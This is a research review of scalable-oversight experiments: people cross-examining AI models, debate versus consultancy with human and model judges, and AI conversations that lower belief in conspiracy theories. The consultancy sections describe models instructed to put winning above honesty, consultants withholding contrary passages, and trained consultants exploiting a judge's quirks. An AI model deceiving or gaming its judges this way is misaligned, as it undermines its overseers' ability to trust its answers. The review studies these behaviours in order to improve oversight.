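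The method can also fail. One question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and others. The participant asked whether it was the laissez-faire style. The model answered no, and ranked democratic leadership first, authoritarian second and laissez-faire last. After a reset, the participant asked whether it was the authoritarian style. The model answered no again, but this time ranked authoritarian leadership last. Both replies ruled out the authoritarian style, which was the correct answer, and the participant chose "democratic". A reset stops a model from adjusting its next reply to fit its last one, but, as with Tran's fresh chats, it doesn't correct mistakes that come from training.

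### Right answers came after fewer questions

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts, along with those of a replication by the same Anthropic team, and found that people who asked more questions did worse on MMLU. One might expect the reverse if cross-examination produced the gains.

| Average number of messages a participant sent | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
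|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 (p = 0.013) |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 (p < 0.001) |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 (p = 0.97) |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 (p = 0.16) |

In the original MMLU data, each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a right answer. In the replication, the drop was 15%. At the replication's rate, a question with an 80% chance of a right answer after one message would have a 64% chance after six. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add that the replication used a stronger model and that accuracy in the original data was highest when people sent no messages.

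If people send more messages before wrong answers than before right ones, questioning may be misleading them, because each reply gives the model another chance to make a wrong answer sound right. People may also ask more when a question is hard. Suppose a participant finds 60 of 100 questions easy, sends one message about each and gets 57 right. She sends eight messages about each of the 40 hard questions and gets 20 right, compared with the 10 she would have got by guessing. Questioning the model doubled her score on the hard questions, yet she sent an average of 2.8 messages before her right answers and 7.1 before her wrong ones.

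The second reading seems more likely. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students chose which exam questions to discuss with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They discussed only 36% of them, presumably skipping many whose answers they thought they knew. The lack of any relation on QuALITY also fits this reading, because the time limit kept everyone from reading the story, which made most of the questions hard.

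The transcripts could support a better test than the one reported. Every participant in a group worked on the same questions, so a researcher could compare long and short conversations about the same question. This would control for the question's difficulty, but not for what each person already knew. An experiment that set the number of messages at random would show whether the length of the conversation itself has an effect.

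### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Recchia and colleagues propose that much of the gain on MMLU came from people following a simple rule of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, knows which 40 they are, and guesses on the rest. The model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't.

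| Right answers | The 40 she knows | The 60 she doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She answers alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| The model answers alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| She answers if she knows, otherwise defers | 40 | 36 | 76 |

She and the model together score 21 points higher than she does alone and 16 points higher than the model does alone, although she never examined an argument. She also accepted every wrong answer the model gave on questions she didn't know. These were 24 of its 40 errors, so her overreliance was 60%.

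The same arithmetic comes surprisingly close to the real result. If the MMLU participants either knew an answer or guessed blindly, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Deferring on the rest to a model that is right 57.2% of the time would give them 75.6%, and people with the model scored 75.4%. The estimate is probably a little too high, because the model was presumably better on the easier questions that people also knew, and so worse on the ones where they deferred. If it was right on 70% of the questions they knew, deferring would have given them only about 70%, and cross-examination or better prompting would have to explain the remaining five points.

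For QuALITY, the calculation gives about 72%, but the actual figure was 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would not have helped there because nobody had time to read the story. That may be slightly overstated, because unaided people scored 48.6% when guessing would give 25%, so they must have picked up something by skimming. But the gap between 72% and 76.8% could reflect real checking on this task, where participants could search for the model's quotations.

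Let *k* be the share of questions that a person answers herself, *h* her accuracy on them, and *m* the model's accuracy on those same questions. The rule then beats the model by *k*(*h* − *m*). In the example this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 16 points. The gain shrinks as the model improves, and if the model is right 95% of the time, it is only 2 points. If she is also wrong about 4 of the 40 answers that she thinks she knows, she scores 2 points lower than if she had accepted all the model's answers. This is why Recchia and colleagues say that the rule offers no lasting form of oversight. It depends on the person knowing things that the model does not, and she will know fewer of them as models improve.

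Sheffer and colleagues turned the idea into a measure that researchers can calculate before any discussion. They group questions by how confident the better performer is and look for confidence levels at which the partner is more often right. The measure is the accuracy the pair would gain by using the partner's answers at those levels. For pairs drawn from Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was zero, because the weaker model was not more often right at any level, even when the stronger one was unsure. Discussion did not bring either model up to the stronger one's original accuracy. The stronger model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%, and the weaker one's rose from 71.9% to 78.0%.

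When 30 medical students discussed paediatrics questions with GPT-4 Turbo, the measure was high, and the pairs did better after the conversation than either member had before it. The students had professional knowledge and some sense of its limits, which the rule requires. The human and all-model settings used different questions, languages and answer formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

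Two experiments from 2026 also found gains. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people who answered questions with AI teammates got 81.7% right, compared with slightly more than a third when they answered alone. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed. Teams beat the best AI by nearly as many percentage points, which suggests that most of those answers were correct. Some people also replaced a right answer with an AI's wrong one.

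*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested assistants that search documents before they reply. People using the assistants did better than the assistants alone. The gain was larger with the small models (3 and 8 billion parameters) than with the 70-billion-parameter model, and working with people closed the gap between the 8-billion model and the largest. The rule predicts this pattern, since a weaker model leaves more for a person to add. Any other account in which people catch errors also predicts it, because a weaker model makes more errors.

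### When people have little knowledge to fall back on

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to make the rule useless. They gave 192 people binary questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, one per subject, and could talk to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly.

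The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant stated how probable each answer was, before any contact with the model.
2. Half the participants then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned the model freely, with no access to outside sources.
4. The participant stated the probabilities again.

The researchers told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right, and taught them the techniques from the earlier study, such as resetting the conversation, asking for single facts and putting each option as a true-or-false question. This made the study a fair test of cross-examination, although participants spent only about seven minutes on each question.

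Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, significantly more (p = 0.007), so people would have done better by pressing the button that put the original question to the model and accepting its answer. Those who went straight into conversation finished at 69%. Those who first read both arguments finished at 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

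Participants correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions it got right. They were less accurate overall than the model because, although they rejected some of its errors, they also rejected nearly a fifth of its correct answers, which were three times as numerous. At these rates, talking to the model is more accurate than simply accepting its answers only if the model is right less than about two-thirds of the time.

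Based on the probabilities people stated, the conversation multiplied the odds they placed on the model's answer by about 4.5 on average when that answer was right, and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Learning the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time, without any conversation, should multiply the odds by 3. The conversations gave people some information, because people moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. But someone who began undecided would typically have ended about 69% sure of the model's answer when it was wrong.

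Reading both arguments before questioning the model made people more cautious. They multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read the arguments. In an unplanned comparison, they were also right more often when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers found no matching loss when the model was right, whereas Si and colleagues did find one among people who read opposing arguments. The chance to question the model afterwards may explain this difference, but the two studies differ in nearly everything else. The planned test found that reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = 0.43).

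Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer.

| How people reached the right answer | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Drew out contradictions, or combined replies to work out the answer | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| Found out nothing useful | 6 |
| Apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they intended | 4 |
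| Used an outside source | 1 |
| Already knew the answer | 1 |

Questioning therefore seems to have been responsible for the success in 40 of 192 cases, about one in five. The researchers doubt that the technique will keep working, because a model that lies skilfully, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other, would rarely contradict itself.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a good questioner's method. They gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of one participant's conversation, told it to imitate the strategy, and set it new questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best transcripts, from a participant who had unusually long conversations, raised that to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges mostly gave the model more room to reconsider, as a step-by-step prompt does. Lee's finding that Qwen3-8B corrected more of its errors when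 it could write longer replies is consistent with this. If they are right, some of the benefit of asking many questions comes from making the model work longer, which a developer could do without a human questioner.

Unlike on MMLU, the number of messages did not predict accuracy here. This further supports the view that long conversations are a sign of hard questions, because almost all of these questions were hard for almost everyone. If each additional reply reduced accuracy by itself, longer conversations should have been less accurate here too.

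### Checking the model's answer online

These participants could not check anything outside the conversation. In their second, larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with a static explanation and let people use the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, each of whom answered 48 binary questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written a long, reasoned answer to each question, and its conclusions were right 75% of the time.

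Participants gave a first estimate for each question, read GPT-4's answer and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research, each marked as high, medium or low priority. This reverses interactive questioning, since the model chose the questions and the participants had to find the answers.

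The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right on 73% of the questions and those without it on 74% (p = 0.19). Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Among the first 67 people to finish, the guided group did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had more flexible research time.

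On average, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been after reading it. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but it still rose, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims around it.

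One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's guidance sensibly put the meanings of those two words first. It also suggested checking whether the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I" and whether another phrase meant "can only". Both options contained both phrases, so confirming either meaning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a researcher choose between the options. But she will find that GPT-4 was right about the phrases, and may reasonably become more confident in its answer.

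Independent experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They judged that about 40% of all the suggestions, and about half of the high-priority ones, would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. On the three Lojban questions, they approved only 4 of 18 suggestions. A model that has misinterpreted a question can hardly be relied on to identify which of its claims need checking.

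Ten other people did the same tasks using only web searches. They averaged 73%, the same as the guided group, so GPT-4's explanation seems to have added little or nothing to 20 minutes of research. Their scores varied much more than those of people who read GPT-4's answers without guidance, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 others, and two scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than nearly all of them.

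Someone who accepts every answer from GPT-4 scores exactly 75%, so the narrow spread of scores in the main groups suggests that many people stayed close to its verdicts. This protected weak researchers and may have held back strong ones. The evidence that it held back strong ones is thin, because it comes from ten people added outside the randomised trial.

In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the model argued for the answer it favoured, so simply accepting that answer was a strong strategy, and it was hard to do better by checking carefully. Accepting an expert's answer no longer has this advantage when the experimenter chooses which answer the expert must defend and assigns the wrong one half the time.

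## Judges who question an expert that may be arguing for the wrong answer

In *consultancy*, an expert called the consultant argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and a judge who knows less asks questions and decides whether to accept that answer. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. They argued that it would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

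*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with a newer model as the expert. Consultancy is deliberately a worst case, since people don't expect an ordinary chatbot to be wrong that often. The judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant favours, so any accuracy above chance has to come from the arguments, the evidence, the judge's questions or a lucky guess.

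### A story that only the expert can read

Both experiments used hard questions from QuALITY, the story-reading task in Bowman and colleagues' study, but this time only the experts could read the story. The judges saw a question and two answers, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. The stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge rarely helps.

The experts could show the judge short quotations, and software checked whether they were real. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It highlighted matching quotations in green and the rest in yellow. An expert therefore could not pass off an invented passage as genuine, the way a chatbot can, but it still chose which genuine passages to show.

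| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | People, mostly student debaters, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Human judges | Drawn from the same 19 participants | 21, selected from 30 recruits |
| Length | Judge decides when to stop | Three rounds, at most 900 words |
| Judgments | 413 | 953 in the main test |

Khan and colleagues gave a consultant up to 300 words a round and each debater up to 150, so that debate would not have the advantage of more text. To make the experts more persuasive, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and had another copy of the model pick the one it rated most likely to convince a judge.

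### One expert or two

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 78% with a consultant. On a separate batch of 24 questions, they were right 60% of the time with no help.

Michael and colleagues found a similar gap when the experts were people, but not when the expert was GPT-4.

| Expert | Format | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
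|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

The ten-point difference between the human debates and the human consultancies is barely significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also began in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the pool of participants changed in between. The larger experiment found the same ten-point gap with stronger statistical support, which makes the result more believable.

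Judges were better calibrated with debates in both experiments. Khan and colleagues found that judges of debates tended to be underconfident. When the researchers kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions in one version of debate remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. In the earlier experiment, judges who were less than 90% sure were underconfident after human debates and overconfident after human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every format.

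Overconfidence cancelled out nearly all that the judges of consultants had gained in accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judgment by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, worse than if they had asked nothing and said 50%. Someone who is right 74% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure would average −0.98 before any deductions for extra rounds.

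### Reading questions and asking them

Khan and colleagues ran both formats in an interactive and a static version, so their experiment is one of the closest tests of interactive questioning against a static text. In the interactive version, the judge could send a message after each of the first two rounds, and the experts responded in their next arguments. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript.

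Debate was equally accurate in both versions. The researchers found this surprising, because a judge who asks questions can steer the experts towards whatever the judge is most unsure about.

Consultancy is harder to interpret because the static version also contained questions. GPT-4-Turbo asked them, and the human judge read the whole exchange. The comparison is therefore between asking one's own questions and reading a model's, and Khan and colleagues found no significant difference. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearer in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Since debate scored the same in both, consultancy probably did slightly better when the judge asked the questions, but this could easily be chance.

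Even so, judges in these experiments who questioned a single consultant were less accurate than judges who read a debate between two experts without asking questions.

Judges in this test could send only two messages, so it shows little about long cross-examination. No group read a consultant's argument without asking questions, so the experiment cannot show whether questions help. A test with AI judges gives some reason to think they do. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, with a model asking the questions, the model judges became more accurate. The researchers suspect repeated questions made the judges less inclined to agree with the consultant. Extra rounds of debate did not help the model judges and made weaker ones less accurate.

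Letting the judge decide when to stop can also do harm. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came in debates they had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other. Khan's team fixed the number of rounds partly to prevent this.

### The passage the judge does not know about

Both teams read the transcripts of wrong judgments to find out why the judges had erred. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. This contributed to 74% of the errors in the experiment by Khan and colleagues and 52% in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues. Khan's team thought the judge had been too trusting in 14% of the errors.

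The consultants typically quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that contradicted it. Judges often suspected this and asked for contrary evidence. If the consultant offered none, the judge learned little, because that reply was about as likely whether the evidence didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage, but judges had to guess what to ask about a story they had never read.

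Judges of human consultants saw more of the story than judges of paired human debaters (5.8% on average, versus 3.5%) but were less accurate. This was presumably because one side had chosen all the text they saw.

The experts could also learn from a judge's questions which doubts they needed to remove. Khan and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to respond to the judge in whatever way best supported its assigned answer, and told it that winning mattered more than complete honesty. In the other experiment, experts could see the probability the judge gave each answer after every round.

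### When the expert argues better

In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges can recognize a clumsy false argument but are left with some doubt about an honest one because they never catch the consultant out.

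| | GPT-4 consultant | Human consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 74% | about 88% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 13% | 40% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 74% |

(The 88% follows from the other figures if human consultants had the right answer half the time.)

When the consultant is wrong half the time, the earlier formula for accuracy becomes ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of right answers the judge accepts and *b* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Human consultants were more convincing than GPT-4 whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer. They raised *a* by about 14 points and *b* by 27, so accuracy fell. That fall could be due to chance, but a judge's advantage over a weak AI consultant should not last as consultants become more convincing. *a* cannot exceed 100%, while *b* has much more room to grow, and accuracy is only 50%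 when the consultant always convinces the judge.

Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as judge. When they made consultants more persuasive by having them choose from more and more drafts, the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fell. Their explanation is that ordinary training already makes a model good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so selecting the most persuasive draft improves the false arguments more. In debates, by contrast, extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended right answers, and the judge became more accurate. Overall, model judges scored 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate.

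The evidence from human judges is more limited. Two weaker models were much less convincing than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants, and people were less accurate when those models debated each other. This supports the claim that skilled debaters help people, but it does not directly show that skilled consultants harm them.

The fall in accuracy also depends on how readily the judge agrees with the consultant. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out that the model judge in the earlier study agreed with its strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who agrees with it 90% of the time can be right on at most 60% of questions. Their own judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained on human judgments to make it more sceptical. With this judge, training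 a consultant to be more persuasive did not change accuracy, while training debaters raised it by 4 points.

By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. Their arguments also worked less reliably on a different model judge. Arnesen and colleagues think the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against, which a competing argument would have made harder.

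Verified quotations limit how far a persuasive expert can mislead, at least when the judge is a model. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when it saw only the experts' arguments than when it also saw the quotations. It judged much more accurately with the quotations alone than with both, so the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. The human judges seem to have noticed that the quotations mattered most, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they mainly relied on them.

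### Two sides without a rebuttal

A debate gives the judge evidence for both answers, and it lets each expert attack what the other has said. Arnesen and colleagues separated these benefits in an experiment with their model judge, which asked no questions. They compared four arrangements on 433 questions about stories that the judge could not read:

| Arrangement | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for one answer | 68% |
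| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judge accuracy differed by nine points between a single consultant and a debate, and seven of those points appeared even when neither expert had seen the other's argument. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were as accurate in one-round debates, where no one could reply, as in two-round debates.

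In earlier experiments, short debates between people did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues credited their better result to the length, flexibility and interactivity of their debates. Interactivity now looks like the weakest of these explanations, since human judges did just as well with static debates between AI experts.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) used weaker models, rather than people, to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. A critic then examined the answer and decided whether to agree with it, so no one had to defend an assigned position.

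Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, one independent criticism was enough, since the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the full debate or only the opening statements. In early runs, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect either. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not make up for the missing critic, perhaps because it added advocacy but no independent check. A second consultant did help in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, where its job was to argue for the other answer.

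In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of those that followed a consultancy, but in only 31% of those that followed a debate. After debates, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues make a plausible case that a critic helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what it says.

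### What an opponent adds

An opponent who has read the story can look for a passage that disproves a wrong answer, and wants the judge to see it. Without an opponent, the judge can only ask the consultant whether such a passage exists, and a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has a reason to say no.

An opponent's failure to produce counterevidence can be strong evidence for an answer, even when a consultant's denial that any exists is almost no evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier thinks it equally likely that the drug left the market in 2011 or 2014. She asks a consultant defending 2011 whether any source gives another date. It says no 95% of the time if 2011 is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong, so hearing "no" raises her belief in 2011 from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose an opponent defending 2014 finds a convincing, verified quotation against 2011 in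 80% of cases when 2011 is wrong, and in 10% of cases, by quoting out of context, when 2011 is right. Her belief in 2011 rises to 82% if the opponent produces no quotation and drops to 11% if it produces one.

The benefit depends on the skill of the expert defending the right answer. When human judges got a debate wrong, Khan and colleagues most often blamed this expert, who had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the cases. The benefit also depends on whether the judge can trust the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, opposing paragraphs written by ChatGPT worked no better than search results, and the paragraphs came with no confirmed quotations.

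An opponent may help a judge less when the judge can look things up. Human judges' accuracy improved most on questions about stories they could not read. When Khan and colleagues had a weaker model judge stronger ones on general-knowledge exam questions, with no hidden text, debate did not improve the judge's accuracy. People checking ordinary claims can usually search for contrary evidence themselves, so an opponent would help them most when that evidence is hard to find.

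## One tailored message against a conversation: changing false beliefs

The consultants in those experiments argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. In experiments on conspiracy theories, the model is also assigned a side, but it always has to persuade people that their theory is false. The researchers then measure how far belief falls. This shows how strongly each format persuades people, but it is weak evidence of whether they can tell true claims from false ones.

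### Three rounds or one message

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared an AI conversation to a *tailored message*, a single AI-written text that addresses the reader's stated reasons, with no further exchange. The analysis covers 903 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found credible and explained why.
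2. Another model condensed her answer into one sentence, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. She then had a three-round conversation about the theory, read one message about it, or chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.
4. She rated the same sentence again.

GPT-5.2 got the participant's reasons and nearly identical instructions for the dialogue and the message. The main difference was that the message could not end with a question.

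| | Dialogue | One message | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in belief (points) | 14.6 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Started above 50 and ended below it | 23.1% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Left before the final rating | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Factual claims delivered per person | 44.1 | 19.0 | not counted |

Compared with the unrelated chat, the dialogue reduced belief by 0.88 standard deviations and the message by 0.69. Both effects were far larger than that of the chatbot that corrected miscaptioned photographs. Even so, most people who had leaned towards their theory still leaned towards it after the dialogue, and their average rating was about 66.

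The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model) from 58% to 101%. The message may therefore have been little more than half as effective as the dialogue, or equally effective. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points, but the estimated difference was 2.8 points. The data are weak evidence for either conclusion.

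The unequal dropout could have made the dialogue look more effective than it was, because the people who left it may have been the ones it was persuading least. To check this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that no one who left had changed their mind. Under that assumption, the dialogue lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the unrelated chat, and the message lowered it by 10.3 points, about 82% as much. Eight of the 26 dropouts had left after a technical failure kept them from receiving a first AI message.

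The comparison is harder to interpret because people in the dialogue got more than twice as many factual claims, including 15.9 specific, checkable ones against 7.1 in the message. Any advantage of the dialogue could come from the chance to reply, the additional counterarguments, or the longer time spent on the subject. The design can't separate these, but the 25 extra claims and two extra rounds together added only about 3 points.

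### Which ingredients mattered

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 1,290 people and OpenAI's GPT-4, changed one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
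| AI has to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving evidence for it | 10.3 |
| AI may not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The others may have differed from it somewhat, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the standard version's effect.

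Besides facts, the instructions banned critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other reasoned argument, although the model still had to say that the theory was false. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of evidence and argument matters, but not which part of it does. Some of the remaining 3.8-point drop in belief may not be due to persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the other experiment when the chats were on unrelated topics.

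In the version closest to fact-checking, the AI was instructed only to inform. It had to describe the evidence, explain why each claim was true or false, and address the participant's own claims in detail. This version changed beliefs about as much as the one with instructions to persuade, so a model apparently doesn't need such instructions to move people this far.

Short replies had half as many words as the standard ones and about a third fewer claims, yet belief fell at least as much. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply give in to the volume of text. However, both kinds of reply were tailored to the participant's reasons, and no one in either experiment read a generic text.

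### A conversation against a list of facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, used a generic text. They studied conspiracy theories within days of two events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 American adults for the first event and 1,042 for the second. All had commented on the event in ways that suggested a conspiracy belief.

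Half the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news organisations. The other quarter debated cats and dogs with Gemini. The events were too recent to be in Gemini's training data, so the researchers put a summary of the news reporting into its instructions and, in the Kirk experiment, also let it search the web.

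| Effect on belief in the participant's own theory (points) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue compared with unrelated chat | −6.95 | −7.48 |
| Dialogue compared with list of facts | −5.60 | −6.48 |
| List compared with unrelated chat (by subtraction) | −1.35 | −1.00 |

The list therefore had only about 19% of the dialogue's effect in the Trump experiment and 13% in the Kirk experiment. In the Kirk experiment, the list came closer to the dialogue on trust in the official explanation. The dialogue raised that trust by 5.1 points relative to the unrelated chat but by only 2.2 points relative to the list, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. A list of established facts may be better at conveying the official account than at reducing belief in a particular rival explanation.

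Dropout was again uneven. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the dialogue, 3 left the unrelated chat and nobody left the list. The researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their belief, then ran a stricter test that removes the most favourable results from the group with fewer dropouts. The Kirk results held up under this test, but in the Trump experiment it could not rule out that the dialogue was no better than the list.

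In one paper, a single message had about four-fifths of the dialogue's effect, while in the other, a list of facts had less than a fifth. The difference between the texts may explain this gap. GPT-5.2 wrote its message for one reader, answered the reasons she had given, and argued that her theory was wrong. The 15 facts were the same for everyone and did not argue against any particular theory. A person who suspected that the Secret Service had let the gunman onto the roof would have had to work out which facts were relevant.

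The simplest interpretation of both results is that most of the dialogue's effect comes from arguing against the person's own reasons, and that the back-and-forth adds a little more. This is uncertain because the experiments used different models and theories, and none gave the tailored message and the generic list to comparable groups. A generic text that argued against the most common theories might do much better than the list.

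Very little was known about Trump's attacker, so Gemini relied less on facts and evidence than GPT-4 had in arguments about older theories. It more often asked questions, recommended reliable sources and urged caution while facts were missing. This fits the result from the ban on facts and reasoning, because a model can reason about missing evidence even when it has few facts. Belief fell by only about half as much as in the GPT-5.2 dialogue, perhaps because there was less to say against the new theories.

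### Political opinions and the accuracy of what persuades

The advantage of conversation was clearer in a much larger set of experiments on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 76,977 British adults either to a comparison group or to a conversation with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and the issues were politically balanced.

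Some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI. Conversation moved opinion further than the message, by 2.94 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. The paper reports conversation as 41% and 52% more persuasive, which means the message had about 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation. Both figures fall within the 58% to 101% that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found for conspiracy beliefs, although the first paper stresses that conversation is far more persuasive and theirs stresses that it isn't necessary.

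The political conversations also contained more material. They lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read 200 words in about one minute. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Tailoring helped much less here than one might expect from the experiments on conspiracy theories. Giving the model information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, added less than half a point on average. The position was fixed in advance, so the arguments that suited one person probably suited most others, whereas a conspiracy believer may rely on a single odd detail that only a specific reply can address.

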